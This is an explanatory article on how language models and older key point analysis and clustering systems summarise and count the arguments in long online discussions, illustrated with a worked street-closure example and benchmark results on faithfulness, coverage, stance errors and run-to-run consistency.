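# Summarising and grouping the arguments in long online discussions with language models, and how reliable the results are

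## What does it mean to summarise the arguments in a discussion?

Argument summarisation reduces a collection of opinions on a disputed question to a short account of the reasons people gave on each side. An argument here is a claim with a reason for or against the position under discussion. The opinions may come from comments under a news story, a debate on a forum such as Reddit or answers to an open question in a city survey, and there are often hundreds or thousands of them. The result is a paragraph or a list, and in many systems each list entry shows how many comments contained the argument or how many people made it. Programs for summarising online discussions date back to the 2000s. Since 2023, developers have increasingly used large language models, which can write a fluent summary directly from the comments.

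Much of the material comes as a thread, in which a first post, the replies to it and the replies to those replies form a branching tree. A comment's branch is a poor guide to its topic. Barker, Paramita and colleagues (2016), in *The SENSEI Annotated Corpus*, studied reader comments on the Guardian's website and found that the same topic came up in several branches, while single branches drifted from one topic to another. For example, after an article reported that the council in Bury, Greater Manchester, had cut bin collections to one every three weeks, two commenters in separate branches predicted plague.

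### How a debate differs from a news article

A reporter writing a news article does much of the summariser's work by deciding what the story is and putting the main points where readers expect them. In a conversation, according to *ConvoSumm* (Fabbri, Rahman and colleagues, 2021), the main points are scattered across many utterances by many writers, and nobody supplies a topic sentence.

Commenters also disagree, often without stating what they disagree about. *Summarizing Multi-Party Argumentative Conversations in Reader Comment on News* (Barker and Gaizauskas, 2016) analyses the Bury article and its first 30 comments by hand and finds eight issues, meaning questions to which people gave opposed answers. Only one of the eight, whether the new schedule was a good idea, appeared as an explicit question. Nobody asked whether it would attract vermin, though much of the thread consists of people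 answering yes or no. When the question is unstated, a summariser has to infer it from the answers.

People in a debate also repeat each other's arguments. Misra, Ecker and Walker (2017), in *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog*, print six differently worded sentences from online debates on gun control that all argue that criminals will have guns whatever the law says. Someone summarising six news reports of the same event would keep one version and drop the rest, but in a debate the repetition shows how common the argument is. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, give the example of a city survey in which policy makers would want to know that better public transport came up in 8% of the comments, more parks and trails in 4% and high electricity rates in 2%. A list of the three points without the percentages would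 leave out much of what the city wanted to learn.

Both models and people find it hard to follow who answers whom in a long discussion. In *LongSocialBench*, Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models complete discussions, typically about 73,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), with multiple-choice questions about how the exchange developed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, answered 63.0% correctly, while five human readers averaged 72.4%. The models, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than the leading ones of late 2026. The questions test reading rather than summarising, but a model that misreads who conceded what to whom is likely to misreport it.

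### An example: closing a street to cars

Suppose a local website asks whether the council should close a town-centre street to cars, and 30 people post 40 comments, as follows.

| What the comments contain | Stance on the closure | Comments | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air would be cleaner | For | 18 | 9 |
| Shops would lose trade | Against | 10 | 10 |
| Children would be safer | For | 6 | 6 |
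| Disabled drivers would lose access | Against | 4 | 4 |
| A joke | Neutral | 1 | 1 |
| A concession: one of the ten trade posters withdraws the objection | Withdraws a reason against | 1 | Already counted |

Stance is whether a comment supports, opposes or is neutral towards the position under discussion. Each of the first four rows is a key point, one short sentence stating an argument that several comments share. The numbers beside a key point show its prevalence, counted by comments in one column and by people in the other. Cleaner air appears in 18 comments and lost trade in 10, but lost trade was raised by ten people and cleaner air by nine, who posted twice each on average. If the concession is taken into account, the two arguments are level at nine people each. All of these counts are correct, so anyone who reports only one should say which it is.

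To fill in such a table, a program must recognise that a comment about a daughter's asthma and a comment about exhaust fumes make the same argument. Most methods do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, even when they share few words. A group of comments judged to make the same argument is called a cluster, but people disagree about which comments belong together. Reimers, Schiller and colleagues (2019), in *Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings*, asked six researchers familiar with the field to judge how similar pairs of arguments were. Their agreement was 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the Guardian study, some annotators sorted sets of about a hundred comments into an average of four groups, while others averaged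 more than fourteen.

The breadth of the headings affects the counts. A summariser that uses broad headings might merge cleaner air and children's safety into "the street would be healthier", which would then have 24 comments from 15 people, far more than any heading on the other side, even though the comments themselves are the same.

Once the comments are grouped, the summary has to represent each group. An extractive summary uses sentences copied from the source, such as the clearest of the 18 comments on air. An abstractive summary uses newly written sentences. Copied sentences are certain to be someone's own words, but Barker and Gaizauskas objected that single comments taken from separate groups do not show what the dispute was, who took which side or on what grounds. Newly written sentences can show this, but they may attribute to people things they did not say.

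Here is a good abstractive summary of the street thread in three sentences:

> Supporters of the closure argued that the air would be cleaner (nine people, in 18 comments) and that children would be safer (six people). Opponents argued that shops would lose trade (ten people, one of whom later withdrew the objection) and that disabled drivers would lose access (four people). Opinion was almost evenly split, with 15 people arguing for the closure and 14 against.

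And a bad one, which reads just as smoothly:

> Most commenters want the street closed, mainly because the air would be cleaner. A few feared for local shops, but the traders now accept the plan. Commenters also called for more frequent buses.

Nobody mentioned buses. One person withdrew one objection, which is a long way from "the traders" accepting the plan, and nothing in the thread shows that this person keeps a shop. "A few" describes the ten people who made the most widely held argument in the discussion. "Most commenters" is the subtlest error: 24 of the 40 comments favour the closure, but the people who wrote them number 15 out of 30, exactly half. These are failures of faithfulness, the degree to which the discussion supports every statement in the summary. The bad summary also omits children's safety and disabled drivers' access, two arguments that ten people made between them.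 That is a failure of coverage, the degree to which the summary contains the arguments it should contain. (Some papers call this completeness, and Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues use "coverage" for something else, the share of comments that their program managed to match to a key point.)

A summary can do well on one standard and badly on the other. For example, "Nine people argued that the air would be cleaner" is faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out three of the four arguments.

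### From clusters to language models

Summarising a discussion by hand is slow. For the Guardian corpus, Barker and colleagues had 15 annotators write a label for each comment, sort the labels into groups, write a summary of 150 to 250 words and link every sentence back to the groups it drew on. A set of roughly 100 comments took between three and a half and six hours. The automatic methods of the early 2010s mostly grouped comments by topic and showed the one or two top-ranked comments from each group. Other researchers grouped by argument instead. Misra and colleagues trained a program to score how similar two argumentative sentences were, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63, compared with 0.68 between human raters. Reimers and colleagues used embeddings to group arguments. The resulting groups had no descriptions, so someone still had to read each one to learn what it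 was about.

Key point analysis, which a team at IBM introduced in 2020, summarises each group of similar arguments in a sentence and counts the arguments in it. In *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) asked a professional debater to write up to seven key points for each side of 28 controversial topics, without seeing the arguments that members of the public had contributed. Crowd workers then compared about 6,500 of those arguments with the key points. They matched 72.5% of the arguments to a key point, found that about 5% fitted none, and could not agree on the remaining 23% or so. A short list can therefore cover most of the arguments a crowd makes, at least on familiar topics. On whether to ban homeschooling, for instance, the most common argument for a ban, made in 61 contributions, was that ordinary schools teach social skills. Later that year, Bar-Haim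 and colleagues automated the debater's part by selecting key points from the comments themselves. When their program had to assign every argument to one of ten key points, 79% of the assignments were right. A competition in 2021 drew 17 teams. Its organisers, Friedman, Dankin and colleagues (2021), wrote in *Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task* that key points should be brief, central to the topic, clear in stance, neither too broad nor too narrow, and distinct from one another. All this work on arguments used short texts that contributors wrote on request, under a length limit. The contributors were not replying to one another, so the texts include no concessions or points repeated in a quarrel.

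With language models, researchers returned to summarising real threads. In *Indicative Summarization of Long Discussions*, Syed, Schwabe and colleagues (2023) clustered the sentences of debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and compared 19 models at writing a label for each cluster. GPT-3.5 wrote the best labels. The result resembles a table of contents, and the people who tried it preferred it to the alternative views for exploring discussions of hundreds of arguments. The method also discards the roughly 23% of sentences that only manage the conversation, such as "I agree with you". This removes chatter, but it could easily remove the concession in the street thread too. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) put four language models into the older key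 point systems and a new one of their own, and got substantially better summaries. The smallest of the four, Qwen3-32B, did best, ahead of GPT-4o. The models in published tests are much older than the current ones. *ThreadSumm*, an April 2026 paper on a method for summarising nested threads, reports results for GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.

### Who uses the summaries, and what an error costs

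Readers are the largest group. The Washington Post has added machine-written summaries to its comment section, and Nieman Lab's *The Washington Post is launching an AI heavy subscriber only comments system* quotes the newspaper as saying that they let subscribers "immediately understand their peers' dominant takeaways". In the street thread, "dominant" could mean cleaner air or lost trade, depending on what one counts. Critical Read's *Washington Post readers revolt against Bezos's editorial board* reports that the summary is the first thing readers see when they open the comments. The essay also quotes the summary of more than 7,000 comments on one editorial as evidence of how readers reacted. Few people will check that summary against the comments. For most readers, an error means a mistaken idea of what other people think, which is a small harm to each of them but adds up over a large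 audience. Errors in product reviews can also lose shoppers money, and Slashdot's *Reddit Is Turning User Conversations Into AI-Powered Product Reviews* (2026) relayed that Reddit began turning its users' conversations into such reviews in November 2026.

Moderators need the arguments grouped more than they need a written summary. On platforms such as Polis, participants vote on each other's short statements. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) note in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that moderators of large conversations may have to remove statements that are too similar, to save people's time. If a program groups "my father can't walk from the car park" with statements about lost trade, because both are about people no longer coming into town, a moderator could delete it as a duplicate. Nobody would then get to vote on disabled access.

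Summaries appeal to officials because they save labour. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that properly interpreting one such public dialogue takes dozens of hours and requires someone comfortable with statistics. But when an official relies on a faulty summary, other people bear the consequences. A council that read only the bad summary above might close the street without providing parking for disabled drivers, because it never learned that four residents had raised the issue. A list that links each key point to the comments behind it lets a careful official catch the errors about the buses and the traders' compliance, but it doesn't help the official find arguments missing from the list.

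Researchers who study public opinion, or how people argue, use the summaries as data. A study of 500 threads can tolerate a fair number of comments misfiled at random. Systematic errors are worse, because adding more threads does not cancel them out. For example, if a researcher wants to count people but the program counts comments, the results will overstate the views of whoever posts most.

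## How do models sort comments into groups of arguments?

To fill in the table for the street closure, a program has to identify the arguments and the comments that make each one. Some systems write a list of key points, then match comments to it. Others group similar comments, then describe each group. A third approach uses a series of prompts to have a language model do both jobs. The order matters because later steps rarely correct an early mistake. If the list of key points omits disabled access, no comment can be matched to it. If a group mixes two arguments, no single sentence will describe it well.

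Systems for key point analysis usually need someone to separate the comments for and against beforehand, as annotators did for their test data. On a real thread, another program would have to do this, and its errors would carry over into the groups.

### Matching comments to a list of key points

The 2020 system from Bar-Haim and colleagues, which later papers call BarH, first selects candidates, comments that could each stand alone as a key point. In the tests on arguments, a candidate had to be a single sentence of at most 12 tokens. It could not begin with a pronoun ("They will all go bust" means little by itself), and it needed a high score from a model trained on human ratings of argument quality. A second model, trained on about 24,000 pairs of arguments and key points that people had labelled as matching or not, then scores how well each comment matches each candidate. BarH assigns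 each comment to its best-scoring candidate if the score exceeds a threshold. It then ranks the candidates by how many comments each received. Working down the ranking, it deletes any candidate that matches a higher one too closely and moves its comments to the remaining candidates.

Suppose three of the 14 comments against closing the street qualify as candidates: "Shops would lose trade", "Local businesses will suffer without drivers" and "Disabled drivers need to park nearby". The threshold is 0.856, which Bar-Haim and colleagues used for arguments; the other scores here are made up. Six comments score highest against "lose trade", four against "businesses will suffer" and three against "disabled drivers". The remaining comment, "My father can't walk from the car park", mentions neither disability nor driving, and its best score is 0.70, so it is left out. The two candidates about trade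 match each other at 0.90, so BarH deletes the one with fewer comments and moves its four comments to "Shops would lose trade". The result is ten comments on trade and three on disabled access. If the operator drops the threshold in the final step and gives every comment to its nearest key point, the missing comment is included, but so is any other unmatched comment, such as the joke if it were among the opponents' comments.

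Bar-Haim and colleagues measured how matching fewer arguments affects accuracy. With ten key points, 91.5% of BarH's assignments were right when it matched only the 60% of arguments with the highest scores, compared with 79% when it matched all of them. On a survey of residents of Austin, Texas, with 20 key points, the figures were 76% and 51%. They point out that even inaccurate matching can be informative. If 10% of comments are matched to a key point and half of those matches are wrong, 5% of the comments still make that point. This is fair if the aim is to find out which points matter, but it is less reassuring when comparing two key points of similar size, because their error rates may differ.

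A key point copied from a comment can also include unwanted detail. The top key point in the Austin survey, which matched 9% of the comments, was "Consider a monorail system to help traffic congestion". The comments that matched it best complained about traffic but did not mention a monorail. Someone who read only the list would conclude that about one respondent in eleven wanted a monorail.

SMatchToPr, described by Alshomary, Gurcke and colleagues (2021) in *Key Point Analysis via Contrastive Learning and Extractive Argument Summarization*, chooses its key points differently. Its matching model is trained on pairs of arguments and key points to move the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of non-matching pairs further apart. The program then links any two good-quality sentences whose match score is above 0.4 and ranks them with a variant of PageRank, an algorithm for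 ranking web pages by the links between them. With the published settings, four fifths of a sentence's importance comes from the sentences linked to it, weighted by the strength of each link and the importance of the linked sentence, and one fifth comes from its own quality score. In the street thread, a comment on trade that resembles the other nine would tend to rank above one that resembles only two. Finally, SMatchToPr goes down the ranking and skips any sentence whose match score with an already chosen one is above 0.8. It did best of the systems entered in the 2021 competition, although BarH, which Friedman and colleagues ran for comparison, produced clearly better key points than any of the entries.

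Both programs can use a language model with few changes. Altemeyer and colleagues gave the model all the arguments on one side of a topic and asked it for either 12 to 20 candidate key points or four to eight finished ones. The older software then removed duplicates and matched the arguments as before. With this method, nobody in the discussion needs to have written a good key point.

### Clustering first and naming the clusters afterwards

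USKPM, the system from *Do You Hear The People Sing?* (2023), first converts each comment into an embedding, which is usually a list of hundreds of numbers. Clustering works poorly with so many numbers, so UMAP reduces them to a few (two to five in Altemeyer and colleagues' tests) while trying to keep neighbouring comments close together. HDBSCAN then finds regions where many comments lie close together and makes each region a cluster. It doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance, and it leaves comments in sparse regions unassigned. USKPM adds each unassigned comment to the most similar cluster if the match is close enough, and a small language model, FLAN-T5, writes a key point for each cluster.

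Of the 24 comments in favour of the closure, 18 are about cleaner air and six are about safety. Most of the comments on air mention fumes, pollution or breathing, so their embeddings lie close together. The comments on safety mention children, crossings and the walk to school. The comment about a daughter's asthma belongs with cleaner air, but it also mentions a child, so its embedding may lie between the two clusters. If it does, HDBSCAN leaves it out, and the next step adds it to the nearer cluster. If that is the safety cluster, the list will show 17 comments on air and seven on safety, and readers won't be able to detect the error from the list. If several comments about children's lungs are misplaced in this way, FLAN-T5 may well produce a key point such as "Children would be healthier and safer", which mixes the two arguments.

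MCArgSum, Altemeyer and colleagues' own system, is designed to prevent this. It measures similarity with an embedding model trained on ArgKP21, the dataset from the 2021 competition, to detect when an argument matches a key point. Two arguments for the same key point should therefore get a high score even if they share few words. In *Enhancing Argument Summarization* (2024), this kind of training had already more than doubled the Rand index, a measure of how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together. *Exploring Key Point Analysis with Pairwise Generation and Graph Partitioning* (2024) also replaces general similarity with a score for whether two arguments share a key point.

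MCArgSum uses these scores to group the comments, starting with each comment in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose members match best on average, and stops when no pair of groups reaches the threshold. A high threshold might leave the ten comments on trade in separate groups about passing customers, deliveries and empty premises, while a low one could merge all 14 objections into a single group, "fewer people would be able to get into town".

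MCArgSum then sends all the clusters to a language model in one prompt, with an instruction to write key points that don't overlap. Because the model receives the clusters together, it can word the key points for two similar clusters so that readers can tell them apart. The prompt also includes a warning that the clusters are imperfect and a request for a sentence that fits most of the comments in each. This keeps misplaced comments from affecting the wording, although they are still counted. If three comments on disabled access ended up in the trade cluster, the key point would still be "Shops would lose trade", but its prevalence would be 13 instead of 10.

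### Prompting a language model for every step

Developers can also use a language model for every step, with separate prompts to list the topics in the discussion, assign each comment to a topic, and summarise the comments under each topic. When there are too many comments for one prompt, developers split them into batches and then use a model to merge the lists of topics. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) applied the first two steps to 214,646 claims. GPT-4o listed the topics in each of 15 random batches of 5,000 claims, merged the lists into eight topics and assigned each claim to at most one of them. It left 18,340 claims, or 8.5%, in a category called "other".

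In *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online advice, six models read posts one at a time and, for each post, either chose a topic from the existing list or proposed a new one. They produced 930 labels, which Claude Sonnet 4 reduced to 70 categories. Four models then assigned each post one to three of these categories. The order of the posts matters in this method because topics proposed for early posts become options for later ones.

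The 40 comments on the street closure fit easily into one prompt. If asked for topics, a model might return "air quality", "child safety", "local shops" and "disabled access". These are not yet arguments, because "local shops" would include both the ten objections about trade and any comment from a supporter who thinks that shops do better on a car-free street. To get arguments, the prompt has to ask for claims with reasons, or handle each side separately. A language model should have an advantage over word-based similarity when assigning comments to groups. "My father can't walk from the car park" is easy to place if the model can infer that the father needs to be driven closer. The concession is harder. The model may file it under "Shops would lose trade" because it mentions shops, raising the count to 11, although its writer has just withdrawn that objection. The last prompt would then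 give the model all 11 comments to summarise.

*Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) notes that when a model merges topic lists from several batches, it may also combine unrelated topics or change how broad they are, because it has little context at that point. For example, "disabled access" and "access for deliveries" look like near-duplicates to anyone who sees only the headings.

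Some direct evidence suggests that prompting produces coherent groups. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) had Qwen3-235B group the arguments in the ArgKP21 test set and write a key point for each group, without tuning the model or working much on the prompt. Annotators then picked out the arguments that expressed each key point's reasoning. They accepted 85.7% of the model's assignments, compared with 68.3% of those in the dataset's own labels, which have known flaws. The model's figure ranged from 72% to 93% across the three topics, and each topic had only one annotator. It also doesn't account for arguments the model wrongly left out of a group.

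### Why opposite arguments can end up together

A clustering program that uses only the distances between embeddings can easily put opposing arguments in one group. Embeddings mostly record what a text is about, and people who disagree are usually talking about the same things. "Shops will lose trade if the street closes" and "Shops will gain trade if the street closes" differ by one word in eight. That word reverses the meaning but may have little effect on the embedding of the whole sentence.

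Even recent embedding models often return arguments on the wrong side of a claim. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three models a claim and an instruction to find arguments either supporting or attacking it. Of the arguments returned by the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. The researchers then deleted words from the request one at a time. Removing "supporting" or "attacking" barely changed the similarity scores, so the model was matching the subject and making little use of the instruction.

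Training the model on examples in which only the stance was wrong cut stance errors to 2%, but the model then returned more arguments that took the requested side on a different claim. Their share rose from 5.6% to 12.9% on a set of arguments written by GPT-5. More varied training examples reduced this side effect in the stronger models. Sparacino and colleagues tested search rather than clustering, but both depend on the same distances.

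Match scores can have the same weakness. When Bar-Haim and colleagues applied BarH to product reviews, its most common error was to match a comment to a key point of opposite polarity, such as praise to a complaint. They had expected this, because arguments and key points in the training data were always on the same side. Separating supporters from opponents before matching removes most of the problem. It doesn't help with a comment like "Good for our lungs, terrible for the shops", which belongs on both sides. A program that allows only one stance per comment will put half of it on the wrong side.

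### Choices that change the counts

The threshold for treating two texts as the same argument has the most visible effect on the groups. When Bar-Haim and colleagues used their usual threshold of 0.856 on reviews of a single feature, such as the battery life of a music player, about 90% of the comments on most topics fell under one key point. After checking results on a development set, they raised the threshold to 0.999. A threshold chosen for one model does not transfer to another. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which compares how four language models and a person labelled public comments on a regulation, uses a different embedding model and merges labels with a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more. This threshold was meant to merge paraphrases such as "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access" while keeping distinct concerns separate. Someone has to read examples just above and below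 a threshold to know whether it does this. Few readers of a published summary will know that a threshold was used.

Some systems take the number of groups as an input. The misinformation study tried different numbers of topics, measured how well the words within each topic went together, and chose eight by looking for the bend in the curve. This is a reasonable way to avoid an arbitrary number, but a statistic about words cannot show which distinctions a reader needs. A council would want to know that disabled drivers had a separate objection even if two groups scored better. A prompt can set the breadth of the groups more directly. *TopicMerge* (2026) gives the model sample labels in its prompt and instructs it not to write anything broader. It also asks for labels of one to three words, which is enough for a topic but rarely for an argument.

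Even a list of the right length can mix broad and narrow items. In ArgKP21, Shi and Cocarascu found the key point "Child vaccination saves lives" next to one about preventing the spread of disease, which is one way vaccination saves lives. An argument about contagion fits both. *From Key Points to Key Point Hierarchy* (2023) deals with this by arranging key points in levels, so "Deliveries would be harder" could go under "Shops would lose trade". The reader can then see a count for the general point and for each specific one.

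Whether a comment can belong to several groups also affects the totals. Friedman and colleagues counted only the best match for each argument because only 5% of the arguments had more than one key point. Shi and Cocarascu put the share in ArgKP21 at about 15%. It is probably higher in real threads, where people write more than a sentence. For the Austin survey, Bar-Haim and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each response, although about half the responses had more than one. Suppose a supporter of the street closure writes that the air would be cleaner and that children could cross safely. If each comment can belong to only one group, one of these arguments isn't counted. Counting the comment in both groups includes both arguments, but the percentages can then add up to more than 100 and no longer show how the commenters divide.

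A program can discard comments that fit no group, force them into the nearest one or report them as "other". *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024) criticises USKPM for originally discarding arguments it had not matched, which may remove minority opinions. When Altemeyer and colleagues ran USKPM, they set its similarity threshold for leftovers to zero, so that every argument joined a cluster. In the street thread, this would put even the joke in a cluster. A minimum cluster size can also affect which arguments are grouped. Altemeyer and colleagues required at least three arguments per cluster, so the four comments on disabled access would qualify, but they would not if only two people had made them. Reporting an "other" category seems the most honest option, since it at least tells the reader how much the list leaves out.

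### How the systems compare

Altemeyer and colleagues ran all four key point systems on two datasets. One was the test set of ArgKP21, with three topics. The other, Debate, consists of posts on four topics from an online debate forum, each labelled with the reason it gives. A language model compared each system's key points with a reference list and estimated coverage, the share of reference points that appeared, and redundancy, the share of the system's own list that repeated other items. The two estimates form a weighted score:

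weighted score = ⅔ × coverage + ⅓ × (1 − redundancy)

A perfect list scores 1. In the rows for BarH and SMatchToPr below, the language model wrote finished key points, and the older software then processed them.

| System | Language model | ArgKP21 | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarH | None | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| BarH | Qwen3-32B | 0.925 | 0.900 |
| BarH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.812 | 0.784 |
| BarH | GPT-4o | 0.859 | 0.839 |
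| SMatchToPr | None | 0.856 | 0.805 |
| SMatchToPr | Qwen3-32B | 0.920 | 0.898 |
| SMatchToPr | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| USKPM | FLAN-T5 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| MCArgSum | Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.898 |
| MCArgSum | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.765 | 0.729 |
| MCArgSum | GPT-4o | 0.844 | 0.886 |

BarH with Qwen3-32B came first on both datasets. On ArgKP21, its whole gain over the original came from coverage, which rose from 0.819 to 0.943, while redundancy got slightly worse, rising from 0.093 to 0.109. On Debate, both measures improved. Adding a language model did not always help. Altemeyer and colleagues tried 16 combinations of BarH or SMatchToPr with a language model, and nine beat the original program on ArgKP21, compared with 15 on Debate.

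All four combinations with Llama-3.3-70B did worse than the originals on ArgKP21. Altemeyer and colleagues attribute this to its terse style. On the topic of whether the USA is a good country to live in, it wrote key points such as "Offers freedom" and "Has many freedoms", whereas Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o mostly wrote full sentences. Such fragments are hard to tell apart, and with BarH they raised redundancy on ArgKP21 to 0.250. With MCArgSum, Llama's redundancy was low, but its coverage on Debate was only 0.636, compared with 0.896 for Qwen3-32B, perhaps because a two-word label contains too little detail to match a reference point. Altemeyer and colleagues designed the prompts for GPT-4o and used the same ones for every model, so asking for full sentences might have narrowed the gap.

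These scores rate the list of key points, not whether each comment was matched to the right one, so a system could score 0.925 and still report the wrong prevalence for every key point. The test data were also easier than a real thread, because Altemeyer and colleagues removed arguments that matched several key points or none, as well as those longer than a sentence. This reduced the ArgKP21 test set from 732 arguments to 428.

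Altemeyer and colleagues gave the clustering systems another advantage by trying 37 thresholds for MCArgSum and 48 combinations of settings for USKPM, then reporting the best score for each topic and side. Someone summarising a new thread couldn't choose settings this way, because they would have no reference list to score the results against. Even with this help, the clustering systems did worse on average than BarH and SMatchToPr on ArgKP21, and about as well on Debate. On this evidence, the best way to find out what the arguments are is to give a good language model all of them and ask for a short list, but how best to count them is still an open question.

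### Would a second run give the same groups?

If two runs on the same thread produce different groups, at least one of the resulting tables is misleading. Among the older methods, the original BarH and the clustering step of MCArgSum make no random choices, so they should return the same groups each time they are given the same comments and settings. Other clustering methods start at random. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard implementations often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Its examples of these implementations include BERTopic, the framework that USKPM uses for clustering.

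Language models appear to vary more between runs. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a language model clustered each of two sets of notes five times. Agreement between runs, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was 0.515 for one set and 0.412 for the other. The notes were feedback for improving AI agents, so the figures may not apply exactly to arguments.

The most detailed test of recent models comes from Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*. They gave eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 100 items of customer feedback up to ten times. In each run, the model had to list the main reasons for the feedback, the main complaints or the most wanted features, with a count for each. They compared every pair of runs using a measure they call theme churn. If two lists have K₁ and K₂ themes, and M themes match in meaning across the two, the churn is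 1 − 2M/(K₁ + K₂). Two lists of five themes with three in common have a churn of 0.4. Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Even with the steadiest model, two lists of five themes would typically have only about two in common.

In a second experiment, with 1,000 items and Claude Opus 4.8, churn was 0.765 when the model read everything at once. Splitting the items into ten batches and merging the results, as developers do with long discussions, raised churn to 0.841. When a theme appeared in both runs, its counts differed by about a quarter on average. Bagal and colleagues got these results with the most consistent of the three prompts they tried, which asked for standard labels, stable boundaries and fixed rules for ties. Settling the themes and which items belonged to each before asking the question worked far better. Churn fell to 0.104, and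 the counts for recurring themes were identical in every pair of runs.

These numbers probably exaggerate how much the underlying groups change. The models had to name the top few themes, so a theme that is fifth in one run and sixth in the next counts as a change even if its comments are the same. The result also depends on how strictly theme names are compared. In a repeat of the first test, a looser rule reduced the churn of Claude Fable 5 on 100 items from 0.55 to 0.36. The fixed themes are stable partly because the system looks up assignments it made earlier, and Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the list of themes could bring the variation back. Still, a churn of 0.36 is a lot for a list that may guide a decision, and the models they tested are only slightly older than the leading ones of December 2026.

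The groups depend on which comments the model is given, even when the topic stays the same. Shi and Cocarascu drew several random samples of 30 to 50 arguments on whether governments should regulate social media. Two of the samples led to key points about free expression and harmful content, but one also led to key points about the platforms' accountability and influence on society, and the other to key points about crime and users' data. When a summariser processes a long thread in batches, its key points will vary in the same way from one batch to the next.

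A model can group comments the same way on every run and still group them wrongly. For example, if it always puts every comment about access under "shops", the four objections from or about disabled drivers will be missing from the results. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) makes this point about an older method, which finds topics from word counts. It proposes comparing runs and also testing the method on artificial data where the true topics are known.

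For a single thread, it makes sense to run the grouping several times and check any argument that appears in only some of the runs. This can be inexpensive, as Bagal and colleagues spent about $51 on 30 runs of Claude Fable 5 on 1,000 items. For comparing threads, or the same discussion over time, a fixed list of key points is better, because otherwise a change in the counts may come from the program and not from the public. The list will gradually go out of date. If a council reused last year's list for a new closure, an objection about ambulances that wasn't on the list would end up under "other" or in the wrong group, so someone would need to read the comments under "other" each time and add to the list.

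## How do models cope with replies, concessions and very long threads?

Clustering and key point matching treat a discussion as a set of separate comments, so they lose track of who replied to whom.

### What a flat list loses

In the street thread, the comment about asthma might read "This is what set off my daughter's asthma", in reply to a complaint about exhaust fumes. Read with that complaint, its parent comment, it is an argument for cleaner air, but without it a reader can't tell what "this" refers to. Irony causes similar trouble. "Lovely, nothing brings in customers like an empty street" is one of the ten objections about trade, but a program that sees only that sentence may count it as support for the closure. Another commenter writes that there is a car park behind the church and that everyone would breathe more easily. The remark about breathing belongs with cleaner air wherever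 the comment appears, but only the reply link shows whether the remark about the car park is a response to the fear for the shops or to the objection about disabled drivers.

The concession is harder still. Suppose it reads "Fair enough, I was wrong about the shops". The program has to recognise this as a withdrawal, and it needs the usernames, because without them the writer could be an eleventh person who never raised the objection. An accurate summary would say that ten people argued that shops would lose trade and that nine still thought so at the end. It would be wrong to say that ten people think so. A council would probably want to know about the nine and what changed the tenth person's mind, which is in the comment above the concession.

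The reading test by Liu and colleagues shows which of these tasks are hard for models. Each question had four options, so guessing at random would give a score of about 25%.

| What the question asks about | Average of 18 models, plain prompt | Claude Opus 4.7, told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| What a comment means in its immediate context | 59.8% | 79.4% |
| How a reply relates to its parent | 50.7% | 71.9% |
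| How an exchange changes over time | 43.0% | 70.8% |
| One person's stance across several comments | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| How positions are distributed over part of the thread | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| How branches differ from one another | 38.6% | 59.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst at working out how positions are distributed, which is a summariser's main job. Following a concession requires tracking an exchange over time and tracking one person across comments, and the model got about a third of the questions testing these skills wrong.

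Liu and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 parts of the solution on 510 of the questions. It scored 63.1% without help, 66.7% when told which comments mattered, and 81.4% when instead given the correct label for how to treat each comment for that question. With both kinds of help, it scored 98.6%. Adding up the comments is apparently easy once each has been read correctly. This suggests showing a model each comment with its parent and author, having it label the comment as making, answering or withdrawing an argument, and then using ordinary code to do the counting. However, people supplied the labels in the experiment, and a model's own labels would contain some of the misreadings that the test exposed.

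### One prompt, batches or the reply tree

The simplest way to preserve the reply structure is to put the whole thread into one prompt, giving each comment a number, an author and the number of the comment it answers. Until recently this was impossible for long threads. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists the context windows of successive models, the most text each can process at once. ChatGPT's was 4,096 tokens in November 2022, GPT-4 Turbo's was 128,000 a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6's was a million in March 2026. A typical thread from the reading test, at 73,000 tokens, would have needed at least 18 batches in 2022. A million tokens fits about 5,000 comments of 200 tokens each.

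Models can misunderstand a thread even when it fits in the context window. All the threads in the reading test fitted, and the models still made the errors above. Accuracy fell only slightly as threads got longer, with a correlation of −0.18 between length and accuracy. The longest thread had 119,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show what happens at a million.

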